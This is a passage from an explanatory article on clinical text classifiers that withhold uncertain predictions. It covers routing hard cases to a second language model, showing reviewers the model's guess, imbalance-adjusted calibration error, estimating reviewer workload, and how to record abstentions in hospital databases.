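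GPT-5-nano was much worse than BioBERT overall, with an F1 score of 0.765 against 0.911, but the two models made different errors. BioBERT had 94% precision and 88% recall, and it tended to miss hedged statements, such as one that stomach discomfort "may be related" to a drug. GPT-5-nano had 78% precision and 95% recall. A weaker model can still help if it makes fewer errors than the first model on the texts it receives.

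Kondadadi and Ortega chose those texts with a simple statistical model trained to predict when BioBERT was wrong. It used 18 features, including BioBERT's confidence, the length of the text and whether it contained phrases such as "caused by". They compared this method with several others on 500 texts. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracy.

| Texts sent to GPT-5-nano | Number sent | Errors in 500 texts | F1 score |
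|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26 | 0.911 |
| Random texts | 35 | 31 | 0.903 |
| Texts that BioBERT scored below 0.95 | 11 | 23 | 0.921 |
| Texts chosen by the learned rule | 35 | 21 | 0.928 |
| Only those where switching models fixes an error | 10 | 16 | 0.945 |
| All | 500 | 83 | 0.765 |

The learned rule sent 7% of texts to the second model and removed five errors. The ordinary threshold sent only 11 texts and removed three errors. A difference of two errors could easily be chance, and according to the paper, F1 differences below 0.01 may not be significant. The threshold also had a small advantage because 0.95 was the best of five values tried. The results support using a second model more than they support the learned rule. Sending random texts made the system worse, so the choice of texts matters.

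No routing rule could have fixed the remaining 16 errors, because both models were wrong on those texts. A person might have caught some of them.

The gains were larger on a second task, which sorted treatment outcomes in hospital discharge summaries into effective, adverse or neutral. Sending 16.8% of cases to GPT-5-nano raised the F1 score from 0.887 to 0.980, while a threshold of 0.95 sent 26.2% and reached 0.971. The reference answers came from two other language models, and the researchers kept only the 84% of cases on which those two agreed. This removed many of the ambiguous cases that a threshold would normally withhold, and it may favour a language model as the second opinion. An expert who checked 139 of the answers agreed with all of them, but this check doesn't correct for the excluded cases.

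Cost is a stronger argument for this design. At a deferral rate of 7%, a hospital with 10,000 notes a day would send 700 to the language model. If each call costs 50 times as much as running BioBERT, as the paper assumes, the total cost is about a tenth of sending everything to the language model. The extra calls may still not be worth their cost. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Fanconi and van der Schaar in which passing medical questions to a second model based on the same confidence signal did not improve cost-efficiency. Using an outside provider's model also means sending patient data to that provider, so the hospital needs a suitable agreement or a model it can run itself.

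### Showing reviewers the uncertain guess

When a case goes to a person, the system can hide its uncertain answer or show it. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, propose showing it, an approach they call guided deferral. Their language model reads reports of spinal MRI scans and judges whether the spaces around the nerves are too narrow at each of six levels of the lower back. For each judgment, it writes a probability, the best reason to think narrowing is present and the best reason to think it isn't.

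In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who weren't spine specialists judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. Each person answered alone first. If the answer differed from the model's, the person saw the model's reasoning and could change the answer. All 20 were more accurate after this step, and their average accuracy was also higher than the model's. They were more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

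The result is promising, but the study can't show that the written reasons caused the improvement. Learning that the model disagreed and looking at the report again might have been enough. A comparison group that saw only the model's answer would have settled this. Specialists might also gain less from the guidance.

An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed people wildlife photographs on which a model had deferred and asked whether each contained an animal. People were most accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but didn't see its prediction. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on half of them, so its predictions were worthless as advice.

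The two results are compatible. In the MRI study, people gave an answer before seeing the model's, so the model's answer couldn't anchor their first judgment. A hospital could do the same by having reviewers record a decision before they see the model's guess. It should also check how often the guess is right on withheld notes. If that accuracy is close to what a reviewer would get by always answering "no", the guess is probably not worth showing.

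Guidance can change total error only in proportion to the share of documents withheld, which was 5.6% in the MRI study. If guidance cut the reviewers' error rate on those documents from 40% to 30%, total error would fall by about 0.6 percentage points.

### Calibration among the uncertain cases

A reviewer who sees a probability of 0.6 needs to know whether it is reliable. Expected calibration error (ECE) hardly helps, because it gives little weight to score ranges with few cases. In the MRI data, about 95% of the correct answers were "no", so most predictions were close to zero and the uncertain ones had little effect on the ECE.

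Strong and colleagues therefore propose an imbalance-adjusted version. They sort the predicted probabilities of "yes" into $M$ bins of equal width and replace each bin's usual weight, $n_m/n$, with

$$\Gamma_m = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{n_m}{n} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in the bin, $n$ is the total, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ the result is ordinary ECE, and with $\gamma = 1$ every bin counts equally. The paper uses ten bins and $\gamma = 0.3$.

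Suppose 950 of 1,000 predictions fall in the lowest bin, where the average probability is off by 0.01. The other 50 are spread over the remaining nine bins, each off by 0.30. Ordinary ECE is $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.025$, which looks excellent. In the adjusted version, the lowest bin has a weight of 0.695 and the others have 0.305 between them, so the error is 0.098. For one of the MRI models, the same adjustment raised the measured error from 0.01 to 0.08.

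A single unusual case can noticeably change the adjusted figure, because a bin with only three predictions still gets a weight of at least 3%. The figure also depends on $\gamma$, which has no natural setting, so it is useful mainly for comparing models on the same data with the same $\gamma$. For a threshold already in use, it is simpler to check calibration directly among the withheld documents, if there are enough of them.

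### Estimating the daily workload

If $N$ documents arrive each day and one reviewer can handle $d$ of them, the number of reviewers needed is

$$\frac{N(1-c)}{d}$$

If a hospital has 1,000 notes a day and the classifier's coverage is 80%, 200 notes a day are withheld for coders. A coder in NHS Scotland handles an average of 60 cases a day, so the hospital needs 3.3 coders for the withheld notes. Three coders would fall behind by 20 notes a day and have a backlog of 400 after 20 working days. Four could keep up, with room for 40 more notes a day. Withheld notes may take longer than the average case, so timing a few dozen of them would give a better estimate.

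When coverage is high, a small drop in it can greatly increase the workload. If coverage falls from 95% to 90%, perhaps because a clinic has adopted a new note template, the number of withheld notes doubles. A daily count of withheld notes would show the increase before it became noticeable in the backlog.

Coverage must also be measured in documents, not labels. In the study of respiratory failure, the mechanism withheld 21% of predictions, but these belonged to 23 of the 45 patients, so a person would have had to open about half of the records. The calculation is simpler for a single-label task because each document has only one label. The memory-scoring system left 5.5% of texts without a label, which would be 550 out of 10,000.

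A hospital with a fixed number of reviewers can set the threshold by how much they can read. If 1,000 notes arrive each day and three coders can read 180 of them, the system can withhold at most 18%. Bondi and colleagues used a similar limit when they searched for the range of scores that gave the highest accuracy when people took over, without exceeding a maximum share of deferred cases. If the cost rules call for withholding more than the staff can read, raising the threshold only lengthens the queue. The hospital then has to hire reviewers, improve the classifier or accept more errors.

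Reviewers should spend some of their time measuring errors. Reading a random 2% of the 800 labelled notes adds 16 notes a day and gives a running estimate of $e$. Having a second person independently reread 5% of the 200 withheld notes adds another 10 and helps to estimate $r$. Mixing the labelled notes into the queue unmarked would keep reviewers from treating them differently.

### Recording an abstention

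A database should never store a withheld label as an empty field or a "no". For each document and each label, it should record:

- whether the system assigned the label, rejected it, withheld it or failed to process the document,
- the score, the threshold and the version of the model,
- whether a person has reviewed the document, and when,
- the reviewer's decision, and whether the reviewer saw the model's guess first.

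The system's decision and the reviewer's belong in separate fields. If the reviewer's answer overwrites the original status, nobody can later calculate coverage or compare the two kinds of error. Keeping the scores also lets the hospital test a different threshold on old documents without running the model again.

The screen that clinicians see should say when the classifier has abstained, because "No heart failure code" could easily be mistaken for a negative finding. "Heart failure: not assessed automatically, awaiting review" is clearer, but the clinicians with respiratory patients missed treatments even after confirming that they understood what abstention meant. A hospital should therefore test its wording by checking whether staff miss more cases when the message appears.

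Researchers who use the database need the same information. In the 1,000-note example at a threshold of 0.8, the system labels 85 notes and withholds 65. Until someone reads those 65, the final number of labelled notes could be from 85 to 150.
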